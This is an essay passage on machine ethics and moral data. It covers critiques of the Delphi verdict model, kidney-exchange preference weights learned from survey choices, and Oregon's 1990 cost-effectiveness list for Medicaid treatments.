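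The result doesn't show that Delphi can distinguish what is from what should be, because the phrase "should have the right" may simply go with agreement in the training data. Delphi also agreed with every statement that Fraser and colleagues tried from a standard questionnaire about moral values, so its agreement is weak evidence. A few of the rights prompts describe wrongs, such as people being held in slavery, and a model that agreed with everything would presumably fail those. But even if Delphi scored perfectly, we wouldn't know how it would judge a particular act, such as moving a homeless man off a bench.

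After "should" was added, Delphi was still predicting what crowdworkers believe rather than making a moral judgement. At most, the change shifted its predictions from their beliefs about the world to their beliefs about justice.

### Genocide, jobs and ten added rules

Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Its developers report that it labelled "mass genocide" negative but "mass genocide for greater good" neutral. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query that calls for more reasoning than Delphi does. A person can weigh the jobs against the killing and see that they don't come close to justifying it. Delphi has no separate step for weighing, and the Norm Bank contained few trade-offs of this sort.

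The researchers tried two remedies. For the first, they had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained a new version with the corrections. Errors on the rights prompts fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent with the original wording, and from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent with "should".

The second was a hybrid that combined Delphi with explicit rules. Software rewrites the query in several ways, splits it into parts such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten rules, including "do not kill", which the philosopher Bernard Gert had proposed as a description of common morality. It then marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other and chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

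(total weight of the verdicts kept) + (number of contradictory pairs not kept together).

Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 is therefore worthwhile only if it contradicts more than three of the other verdicts that are kept. The answer is decided by a majority vote among the kept verdicts, and it was negative for the genocide query.

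The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7 per cent higher than Delphi's on difficult, morally charged queries from the website and 2.0 per cent lower on a sample from the Norm Bank. Users can also see which verdicts and rules produced an answer, which is some of what Buchanan wanted from a program. But "accuracy" on the difficult queries means agreement with the majority of five annotators, and the developers chose the weights according to what worked on similar data. By this test, "do not kill" is worth including because it improves predictions of what people say, and it would have counted as a bad rule if it had made them worse. People who reject genocide as a way of creating jobs don't make that view depend on the result of a survey.

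### Rawls's procedure

The developers had a philosophical precedent for learning from examples. In 1951 the American philosopher John Rawls outlined a "decision procedure for ethics". He proposed collecting people's judgements about particular cases, finding principles that would yield the same judgements, and applying those principles to new cases. He called such a set of principles an explication.

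Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons in their preprint for adopting a version of this. The first was that current AI systems handle abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as when lying would protect someone's feelings. The second was that people disagree about moral principles, so scientists who programmed principles directly would be imposing their own. The developers also argued that the method is useful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, refining common sense might lead to them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If they don't, the method still gives a consistent picture of what many people believe.

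Rawls was more selective about whose judgements to use. He wanted competent judges, people who were reasonably well informed, open-minded and able to understand the interests of others. He also counted only their considered judgements, those made after looking into the facts and with nothing to gain from the outcome. Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank from existing collections and had no direct access to the original workers, so they could hardly have selected them this way. They cite evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. This is somewhat reassuring about the choice of workers, but people can share a hasty judgement. Delphi also doesn't produce an explication. Its 11 billion parameters reproduce verdicts, but nobody can extract a principle from them and assess whether it is a good one.

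In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), someone who finds that a principle conflicts with her verdict on a case thinks about both and revises whichever she has less reason to keep. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements fit together. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the judgements, and they offer the hybrid as a step towards the rest of this process. But the hybrid never revises its rules, and it discards verdicts because of weights and counts rather than reasons, so any reflection happens among the developers.

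### Can a system that gives verdicts stay descriptive?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi was never a descriptive model. A survey of moral opinion reports what people said, including their disagreements, whereas Delphi gives verdicts on acts that may never have appeared in any survey. They argue that moral judgements are prescriptions, so a system that produces them cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. They also point out that conflicting answers are normal in a description of people's views, but a system that gives verdicts is no use as a guide if it contradicts itself.

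This argument does not hold for prediction in general. A program could print "about 80 per cent of US crowdworkers would call this wrong", which is a descriptive claim. But Delphi printed "it's wrong", and visitors could not tell from that wording whose opinion it was predicting.

The developers reply that Delphi predicts judgements without prescribing a moral truth, and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents. They say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions, and that theorists and society at large should debate whether a successor might advise people. The website also warned visitors not to use the output as advice. This answer is reasonable for visitors but less convincing for the applications that Jiang and colleagues put forward. They used Delphi to choose between possible sentences for a story-writing program, keeping those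 it rated most morally positive. Some of them, with other researchers, also used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful acts. These may be good uses, and human raters did find the stories more prosocial. But in both cases Delphi's predictions determine what a program does, because someone has decided that the program should do what crowdworkers would approve of. The predictions alone cannot justify that decision, because of the gap between "is" and "ought".

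Talat and colleagues make a separate objection about accountability, which is a version of the claim about role. The crowdworkers could in principle answer for the judgements they made. Delphi uses those judgements to produce verdicts on cases the workers never saw, and the workers have no control over the results. A visitor who wants to dispute one of these verdicts has no one to answer for it, because no worker gave it and the developers don't endorse it.

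Fraser and colleagues asked whose morality Delphi had learned. They adapted several psychological questionnaires and found that its answers resembled the views of young, educated, liberal Americans, people like those who had probably supplied most of the labels. It gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. It also rejected every statement that allowed harming someone for a greater good, yet approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it killed one worker instead of five. According to press reports, an early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder". By version 1.0.4 the response was "it's acceptable". Neither answer reflected Americans' division over abortion. In a 2021 Pew Research poll, 59 per cent wanted it to be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent wanted it to be illegal in all or most.

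A model could instead report how annotators split. Fraser and colleagues doubt that this would help, and question whether a split of 70 per cent "right" to 30 per cent "wrong" tells us anything about how a machine should act. Suppose that a care-home robot could read a sleeping resident's letters aloud to her visiting son, and 70 per cent of people would approve. If the robot doesn't read them, he has to wait until she wakes up. If it does and the minority is right, it has exposed her private life. A sensible designer might side with the minority because that is worse than making him wait, and the percentages don't measure how bad each mistake would be. They also don't give the probability that the majority is right.

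Still, the figure is not useless. It warns the designer that many people would object, which is a good reason to find out why.

### A perfect predictor in a slave society

Better data and a better model would reduce many of these problems, so suppose the predictor makes no mistakes. Imagine a society of 1,000 adults, of whom 600 are free and 400 are enslaved. Among the free adults, 570 approve of slavery. Everyone else condemns it, so 57 per cent of all adults approve. Developers in this society build a model that always predicts the majority's verdict correctly. For "helping a slave escape", it outputs "it's wrong", and it scores 100 per cent when they test it against human labels.

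Suppose a model is trained in a society where most people accept slavery, and it matches every human label in a test. A second model gives the same answers except that it condemns slavery. If slavery comes up in 2 per cent of the test questions, the second model scores 98 per cent. The developers would judge it the worse model and train it to stop condemning slavery. Accuracy against human labels therefore cannot show that the minority who condemn slavery are right.

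The result also depends on whom the developers ask. If they survey only free adults, approval rises to 95 per cent. If half the population were enslaved, the free adults held the same views and no enslaved people approved, approval among everyone would be 47.5 per cent and the model's verdict would reverse. Someone has to make a moral decision about whose judgements count before the model has any data to learn from.

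Now suppose that abolitionists persuade 71 of those who approve to switch sides. Then 499 people approve and 501 don't, and the retrained model classifies slavery as wrong. If "wrong" meant "condemned by the majority", slavery would have become wrong when the seventy-first person was persuaded, and the abolitionists would have been mistaken until then, which is very hard to believe. This example doesn't refute ideal-adviser theories, but those theories don't support a model trained on what people say now.

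A defender of forecasting could fairly point out that most free adults in this society would judge no better, since 95% of them approve of slavery. But an abolitionist can argue with one of them. He can remind her that she thinks it monstrous to take a child from its mother, and ask why she allows it at a slave auction. He is using one of her judgements to correct another, as Rawls's later method recommends. The hybrid might detect the same conflict, but it would have no basis for favouring one side. Gert's rules forbid depriving people of freedom, but they also require people to obey the law, which in this society protects slave owners. Developers who tuned the weights to match public opinion would have no reason to prefer the first rule.

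Talat and colleagues make a similar point about debate. Moral views improve partly because people dispute what the majority accepts, as they did with slavery. A model that turns existing opinion into verdicts leaves no room for such disputes, and they call the result "populism without democracy". They also contrast moral questions with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. The organisers could weigh the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a crowd's moral verdict.

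### Newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how models from 2025 and 2026 would perform. Newer models would probably do better on the Norm Bank, especially if given a few examples, but a higher score would still measure agreement with crowdworkers.

Delphi was built to make one kind of prediction, but a chatbot can answer several questions about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, on cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The cases varied in the seriousness of the crime and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to close family. The researchers asked each model separately whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

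On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90 per cent of the time, but to the second only about half the time. When the offender was the witness's best friend and the crime was a serious burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. Across the study, the models were much less likely to predict that people would report someone close to them, while their answers about what is right changed much less. So when asked what is right, these models do not just predict what people would do. The "decisions" were written answers, though, and may not match what a model would do with access to someone's email and a way to contact the police.

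The researchers did not ask whether people *think* it is right to report, which is the question closest to Delphi's task. The models' answers about what is right might predict very well what most people would say, or they might be stricter. The researchers suggest that training models to give preferred answers may push them towards idealised ones, but their evidence for this is limited.

The comparison with human answers used only four annotators, who judged 80 of the cases and agreed unanimously on 61 per cent of them. The models ranked the cases in much the same order as the annotators, with correlations above 0.9, but their reporting rates differed from the annotators' by an average of 23 percentage points. This is only modest evidence about how well recent models predict moral judgements. It is weakened further because the researchers wanted to check the models' predictions of what people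 do, but asked the annotators whether each crime *should* be reported. Someone may think that a witness should report her brother and still expect her to say nothing.

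## Kidney allocation: learning moral weights from people's choices

Delphi's developers collected verdicts on almost any act that someone could describe. Choosing which of two patients should get a kidney is a much narrower problem, since only a few facts about each patient seem to matter and researchers can ask about all of them. The neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have worked on it for years, and their book *Moral AI* describes a general method for building people's moral views into software. Lindblom and Gustavsson, in *Computer programs for moral advice*, a 2026 summary of their criticisms, list its five steps:

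1. Survey people's moral views.
2. Find out how much weight people give to different considerations, usually by having them choose between pairs of cases. Researchers call this preference elicitation.
3. Idealise the preferences, to correct biases that come from ignorance.
4. Aggregate individual preferences into a group judgement.
5. Model the decision, so that software can handle new cases.

The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, because respondents say which patient *should* get the kidney and have nothing to gain from the answer. The "moral preferences" these researchers describe are closer to moral judgements than to wants.

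### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Suppose Ana has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Ben has type B and his sister has type A. Ana's husband can give a kidney to Ben, and Ben's sister can give one to Ana. Then Carl joins the exchange, also with type B and a type A donor. Only Ben or Carl can swap with Ana, and either swap results in two transplants. The software that matches pairs still has to choose between them, and its choice normally depends on technical details unrelated to either man.

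Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried using the public's moral preferences to break these ties. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four characteristics of patients that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. The workers named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. The figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three characteristics. Having dependants came fourth, with only 18 in favour. They acknowledge that their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its score, and that more people might have supported characteristics such as a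 criminal record if asked about them directly.

Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Every worker judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness won 94.0 per cent of his comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4 per cent. Age did not always decide the ranking, since a 70-year-old with neither problem won 56.1 per cent and a 30-year-old with both won 43.5 per cent.

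### From choices to weights

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that treats each comparison as a match between two players. Every option has a strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

probability that A is chosen over B = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

With strengths of 1 and 0.25, for example, A wins with probability 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 4 and 1 would give the same probability, and researchers can set the highest strength at 1.

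In practice, researchers know the choices and have to estimate the strengths that fit them best. The fit is rarely exact. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, 63 out of 100 people choose patient *a* over patient *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. The best-fitting strengths are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The model has only two ratios to adjust to fit three percentages.

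In the real survey, the top profile had a strength of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission had a strength of 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second. The strengths reflect how often people choose one patient over another, so they don't show that saving the first is about four times as important. If everybody thought A very slightly more deserving than B, everybody would choose A, and the ratio between their strengths would have no upper limit. The hospital team had the same problem when it tried to add up the family's preferences.

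Freedman and colleagues recognised this difficulty. Their respondents had never compared two patients with three, so the software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then uses the weights only to choose among the sets of swaps that achieve that number, picking the one with the highest total weight. Even a strong preference for young patients therefore cannot reduce the number of people who get a kidney that day.

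The researchers tested this on 20 simulations of an exchange, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the weights were used to break ties. Without the weights, patients were matched at about the same rate whatever their profile, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The difference was mostly among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

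The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The winning percentages give that order too, so in this case a simple count of wins would have worked as well as the Bradley-Terry model. The statistical details therefore matter little, but the ranking has to be right. It puts a 70-year-old below a 30-year-old whenever they are otherwise alike, which some people consider unfair discrimination. Freedman and colleagues don't claim to have settled this. They offer the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other experts.

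### Asking people to explain

The workers on Mechanical Turk did not have to give reasons for their choices. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons. Each interviewee imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, said which characteristics should count, and talked through three choices between pairs of patients.

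Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a standard model would miss. Most models in this field are linear, meaning they multiply each characteristic by a fixed weight and add up the results. If each child is worth two points, a patient's second child adds as much as the first. One interviewee thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had children but would not distinguish between one child and two, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering in either case. No fixed number of points per child can represent that view. Other interviewees ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some counted children only if the children or the patient were young.

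An engineer who knew about these rules could build them into the model, for instance by recording whether a patient has any children instead of how many. But different people had different rules. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, might learn the patterns without anyone specifying them, but doctors and patients would then find it harder to work out what the model was responding to.

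While explaining their reasoning, four interviewees changed their minds about whether a characteristic mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, then began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some thought that more information might have changed them. Another made a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show that people may have considerable doubt about choices that look confident in a survey.

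Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Some hoped it would be less biased than a person, while others feared it would lack empathy. One liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare the person following it any guilt. This idea should worry anyone who accepts the claim about role, because a doctor who follows the computer is still responsible for the choice, even if she doesn't feel guilty.

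### Different answers on different days

Most preference elicitation uses a single survey, which makes sense only if people would give much the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked this by asking the same people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared every time, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions.

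The larger of the two studies included usable answers from 52 people. On three cases where almost everyone agreed, individuals gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. On three cases that divided people, they gave a different answer from their usual one between 12 and 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes. People spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one case, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. The changes may do little harm for any one respondent, since people waver when they see little difference between the patients. But a hospital doesn't need a model for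 the cases on which everyone agrees, and people's answers are least reliable on the cases where it might want one.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for only 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. When the researchers ran the same test on imaginary respondents who followed a fixed rule without error, the figure was still only about 89 per cent. So roughly half of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to identify a model precisely, and people's inconsistency accounts for at most the other half.

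In a larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their response to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on how many characteristics favoured opposing choices. Models trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent.

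Some participants relied more and more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been taking a short cut because they were tired, or working out what they really thought. Software ought to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow a considered change of mind, but both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which version of someone's preferences an AI system should follow, and that researchers need data about people's reasoning.

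Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer co-authored both of these studies and the interview study, so much of the evidence about the method's weaknesses comes from the people who proposed it. The studies don't include a comparison with experts. Doctors on a real allocation committee might change their answers just as often, and nobody would notice if the committee considered each question only once.

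### Three distinctions

Lindblom and Gustavsson call the five-step method highly plausible but think there are better ways to build moral AI. They first argue that developers should train it on information about reasons instead of preferences. The interviews show why this could matter. Some people counted heavy drinking against a patient because he might not look after the new kidney, while others did so because they thought he was partly to blame for his illness. In a survey both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so a model would give drinking the same weight for both.

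Suppose the next patient drank heavily for years but has been sober for the last six. Someone who was worried about the kidney now has little reason to object, but someone who blames the patient has as much reason as before. A model trained only on their earlier choices can't be used to predict how either of them would treat this patient. And if the patient asks why someone else got the kidney, citing a weight doesn't explain much. Freedman and colleagues accept much of this. They write that we want to know what makes an act wrong, because otherwise we can't give comprehensible justifications for controversial decisions.

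Lindblom and Gustavsson also distinguish ranking options from deliberating about them, and say that developers could draw on a richer kind of deliberation than preference elicitation allows. The surveys left little time for it. Freedman and colleagues' respondents spent an average of seven minutes on 28 choices, or about 15 seconds each. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds just from being asked to explain, and they might have changed more if they had argued with one another or heard from a transplant surgeon. They could still have produced a ranking afterwards, and would have been better able to defend it.

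Finally, they distinguish prediction from judgement, and warn that people who confuse the two are liable to misinterpret an AI system's advice. A doctor who sees "Patient A: 80 per cent" could easily think the case for A is strong. In the Bradley-Terry model, it means that a randomly chosen respondent would pick A four times out of five, though every respondent might have found it a close call. Linköping University lists a further reply by Lindblom and Gustavsson to the three researchers, also from 2026.

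### How far richer models can go

A defender of the method can reply that it already takes some account of reasons. Researchers first ask people which characteristics ought to count, which is a question about reasons, and most respondents did not find race an acceptable characteristic to use. The idealising step could correct choices based on mistakes, such as the belief that someone with skin cancer in remission will probably die soon. Researchers can also build models that represent more of how people think.

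Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) did this for jumping a queue in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*. They suggest that a deli customer who has dropped his spoon can probably go to the front for another, but that someone who wants a soda can't, even if the delay is the same. They asked people to judge cases like these and to say how long the delay would be, how much the person would gain, and what would happen if everybody were free to do the same. Their model links the judgements to these other answers, so it can distinguish objections to a long delay from objections to a privilege that not everyone could have.

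This is an improvement on a bare ranking, and it addresses much of what Lindblom and Gustavsson say about reasons, but not their point about prediction. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive, not normative. A perfect model of people's reasons would include the bad ones, and blaming patients for their illnesses may be one of them.

Idealisation is supposed to remove bad preferences, but, as with the ideal-adviser theories, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. A false belief about skin cancer clearly does, but a preference for a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old is harder to classify. Of two respondents who know all the medical facts, one may be thinking of the extra years the younger patient stands to gain, while the other may care less about old people. Researchers who keep the first attitude and discard the second are making a moral judgement, probably a correct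 one, that they did not get from the survey.

The defender also argues that a survey improves on current practice. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees set the weights in most kidney exchanges, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. Patients and the public may not know why one pair ranks above another. A survey lets outsiders see where the weights came from and gives people who may one day need a kidney some influence over them.

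This is a strong argument against current practice. But a committee could also publish its rules and reasons, run the same survey, and explain any decision to depart from the results. It might learn, for example, that most respondents would give priority to parents, and still decide that this was unfair to people who could not have children. Most of the interviewees seem to want something like this. Seventeen of the 20 asked for human oversight, so a method based on public preferences should presumably include it.

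### Letting learned preferences vote

Self-driving cars have prompted a more ambitious proposal. In an online survey called the Moral Machine, Edmond Awad and other researchers asked people whom a car should spare if it had to harm either its passengers or some pedestrians, varying who the passengers and pedestrians were. Ritesh Noothigattu and others used the answers to model the respondents' preferences, and proposed combining the models by a voting method to decide what a car should do in a new dilemma. Freedman and colleagues consider their own work similar, and think it suits narrow domains where it is clear which features matter morally.

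A car has a fraction of a second to act and cannot consult anybody. This is the usual argument for automating such choices, and it is a reason to fix a rule in advance. But engineers and legislators have years to discuss the rule, so the car's lack of time is not a reason to get it from a vote. The design of the survey also settles a good deal before the voting starts. The learned votes can depend on the pedestrians' age and sex only if the researchers include those details in the scenarios.

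Voting on verdicts can also produce a decision that conflicts with what most of the voters believe about the reasons for it. Suppose three people agree that a car should swerve into a wall, endangering its passenger, only if the passenger accepted that risk by getting in and the pedestrians did nothing wrong. The first thinks that both conditions hold. The second thinks that the passenger accepted the risk but the pedestrians were at fault. The third thinks that the pedestrians did nothing wrong but the passenger didn't accept the risk. Each condition has the support of two of the three people, which would justify swerving. But only the first person votes to swerve, so the car drives into the pedestrians.

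## Oregon's 1990 list: ranking treatments by cost and benefit

The kidney exchange used its weights only to break ties. Setting a health budget is harder because money for a transplant could instead pay for dental work, vaccinations or care for the dying. In 1989 Oregon decided to make such choices openly. Its legislature voted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, to every legal resident below the federal poverty line, and to help pay for this by covering fewer treatments. An eleven-member Health Services Commission, which included five doctors and four consumers of health care, would rank treatments from most to least important. Legislators would then set a budget, and Medicaid would cover as many treatments as the budget allowed, starting from the top of the list.

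### Cost per year of healthy life

The Commission started with a method from health economics. Milton Weinstein and William Stason had argued in *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) that the ratio of costs to health benefits gives an index for setting priorities. Oregon applied this to some 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. It ranked them, lowest first, by

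cost / (net benefit × duration).

Net benefit is the expected improvement in the patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and duration is the number of years it lasts. Multiplying them gives the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that the treatment adds. One QALY is equivalent to one year in perfect health, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

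To get the quality scores, researchers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate various permanent problems from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. On a scale from 0 to 1, wearing glasses lowered the score by an average of 0.055, using a walker or wheelchair by 0.373, and trouble with drugs or alcohol by 0.455. Doctors estimated how likely each outcome was after five years, with and without treatment.

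The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), a report for Congress, works through the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections. Without surgery, doctors expected 50 per cent to be in perfect health, 25 per cent to have learning problems and limits on recreation (quality 0.571), 10 per cent to have ear pain or poor hearing (0.783), and 15 per cent to die. The expected quality is therefore

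0.50 + (0.25 × 0.571) + (0.10 × 0.783) = 0.721.

With surgery it rises to 0.962, a net benefit of 0.241. Over 69 years that comes to 16.6 QALYs, so the $1,500 surgery cost about $90 per QALY. A death rate of 15 per cent looks far too high for ear infections, and its fall to 1 per cent with surgery accounts for more than half of the benefit.

### Eighty teeth and one life

The Commission released the list in May 1990. It ranked dental caps for exposed or nearly exposed pulp about as high as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a potentially fatal condition in which an embryo grows outside the womb. The physician David Hadorn made this comparison well known in a 1991 paper. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, use it to explain why the Commission abandoned the list without sending it to the legislature.

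Some made-up figures show how the formula can produce such a result. Suppose a dental cap costs $50 and improves quality of life by 0.1 for five years, a gain of 0.5 QALYs. Suppose also that surgery for an ectopic pregnancy costs $4,000 and improves quality of life by 0.8 for fifty years, a gain of 40 QALYs. Both treatments cost $100 per QALY, so they rank equally.

The surgery costs as much as eighty caps and produces as much benefit as all eighty, so comparing one tooth with one woman's life misreads the list. But many people would still operate on the woman even if it meant leaving eighty people, or eight hundred, with bad teeth. They object to the aggregation, which allows enough small benefits to outweigh a life.

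### Categories and a line-by-line review

For its second attempt, the Oregon Health Services Commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Its *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes how members scored each category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to someone who might need it, and how essential it was to basic care. A member might give infertility treatment a 10 for its value to the individual but a 2 for its value to society. Treatment that prevents death and leads to full recovery ranked highest, followed by maternity care.

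Comfort care for people about to die ranked seventh, in the group the Commission called essential. It adds few QALYs because the patient has little time left. The Commission included it partly because it showed the community's compassion for the terminally ill, which a formula based only on the patient's gain in health would leave out.

Within categories, the Commission ranked treatments by net benefit, without dividing by cost. Members then moved treatments by hand when their positions seemed unreasonable. The Office of Technology Assessment found that 53 per cent of the condition-treatment pairs moved at least 25 lines and 24 per cent moved at least 100, although members thought of this as a fairly minor step. The final list had 709 pairs, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

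The Commission had consulted the public more than most health authorities do. About 1,000 people attended the 47 community meetings from which it took some of its values. But about two-thirds of them worked in health care, so they were hardly typical of the poor Oregonians whose treatment the list would affect.

### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission because the federal government paid part of the cost. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it on 3 August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces his department's reasons. The department found considerable evidence that the list relied on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than people who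 have it do, and the Commission had found the same pattern in its own survey. According to the state's own analysis, replacing the survey scores with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, although Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had little effect on the final list.

Asking disabled people instead would give better evidence about their lives, but it wouldn't remove the whole problem. Under the Oregon scores, saving the life of a man who will then need a wheelchair counts as 0.627 QALYs per year, compared with 1 for someone who recovers fully. If wheelchair users rated their own quality of life at 0.9, saving him would count as 0.9 per year, but an operation that prevented his paralysis would count as only 0.1 per year, down from 0.373. Saving him counts as much as saving someone who recovers fully only if the score is 1, and then preventing paralysis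 counts for nothing. Many people believe both that his life is just as important to save and that preventing paralysis is well worth paying for, and a single scale cannot represent both beliefs.

Oregon dropped the survey scores, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. The plan extended coverage to many people, but according to *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services*, the lists did not save money or lead to widespread rationing, and no other state copied them. The dispute over disability continued. The Health Evidence Review Commission (2022), which now maintains the list, considered limiting its use of QALYs after objections from disabled people and the pharmaceutical industry, among others. In 2024 Terdal, a consumer advocate, thanked legislators for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

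Oregon also changed its formula. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization methodology* multiplies a category weight by scores for effectiveness, need, and effects such as suffering and the vulnerability of those affected. It uses cost only to break ties. Commissioners then had to adjust fewer than 5 per cent of the lines on the list by hand, compared with more than 70 per cent under the previous method. This suggests that they could have stated in advance much of what they had been correcting for, though someone still has to judge how much suffering each condition causes.

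### The rule of rescue

Hadorn thought the 1990 list had failed because cost-effectiveness leaves out the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person facing death, even at great cost. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term in 1986. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach* quotes him as writing, "We throw a rope to the drowning." He saw artificial hearts and transplant teams as medicine's version of that rope. Jonsen thought the imperative had great moral significance but feared it was becoming a compulsion.

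*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* gives a British example from 2005, when health officials in Stoke refused to pay for a patient's Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. They reversed the decision under pressure after the health secretary questioned it. Everyone knew which patient the refusal would hurt, but nobody could name those who would lose out if the money went on Herceptin.

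Identifiability doesn't fully explain the reaction in Oregon. The list named no patients, and the women who would need surgery for an ectopic pregnancy were as unknown as the people who would need dental caps. People seem to have wanted priority for those in the greatest danger, whoever they were. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a reason for giving them priority. If we justify a policy to each person separately, a woman who would die has a much stronger complaint than anyone with a bad tooth, and the dental patients cannot combine their complaints into a stronger one. This argument is more plausible for teeth than for serious harms, since it would be hard to defend saving one life if that meant leaving a million people blind.

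Baron and Ubel suggest another explanation, that people pay too little attention to cost when they look at a finished ranking. They asked 70 people to rate the value of 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each person a ranking built from their own ratings. Twenty-three left the ranking unchanged, but the others tended to move costly and highly beneficial treatments up. These tendencies were weak, with average correlations of only about 0.1, so they can explain at most part of what happened in Oregon. The experiment still shows that some objections to a ranking conflict with the objector's own earlier judgements.

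The low ratings of mild conditions were also suspect. In an earlier study, people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100. By that rating, curing about twelve cysts is as good as saving a life, which hardly anyone believes. Researchers could instead ask people directly how many cures would be as important as saving one life. This could bring the list closer to people's priorities, but the resulting numbers would reflect judgements about who should come first as well as the patients' health.

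Australia's drug subsidy rules allow a limited exception for rescue. *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines* explains that the committee advising on subsidies may apply it to a worthwhile drug when a condition is severe and rare and has no alternative treatment.

### Was the method or the data at fault?

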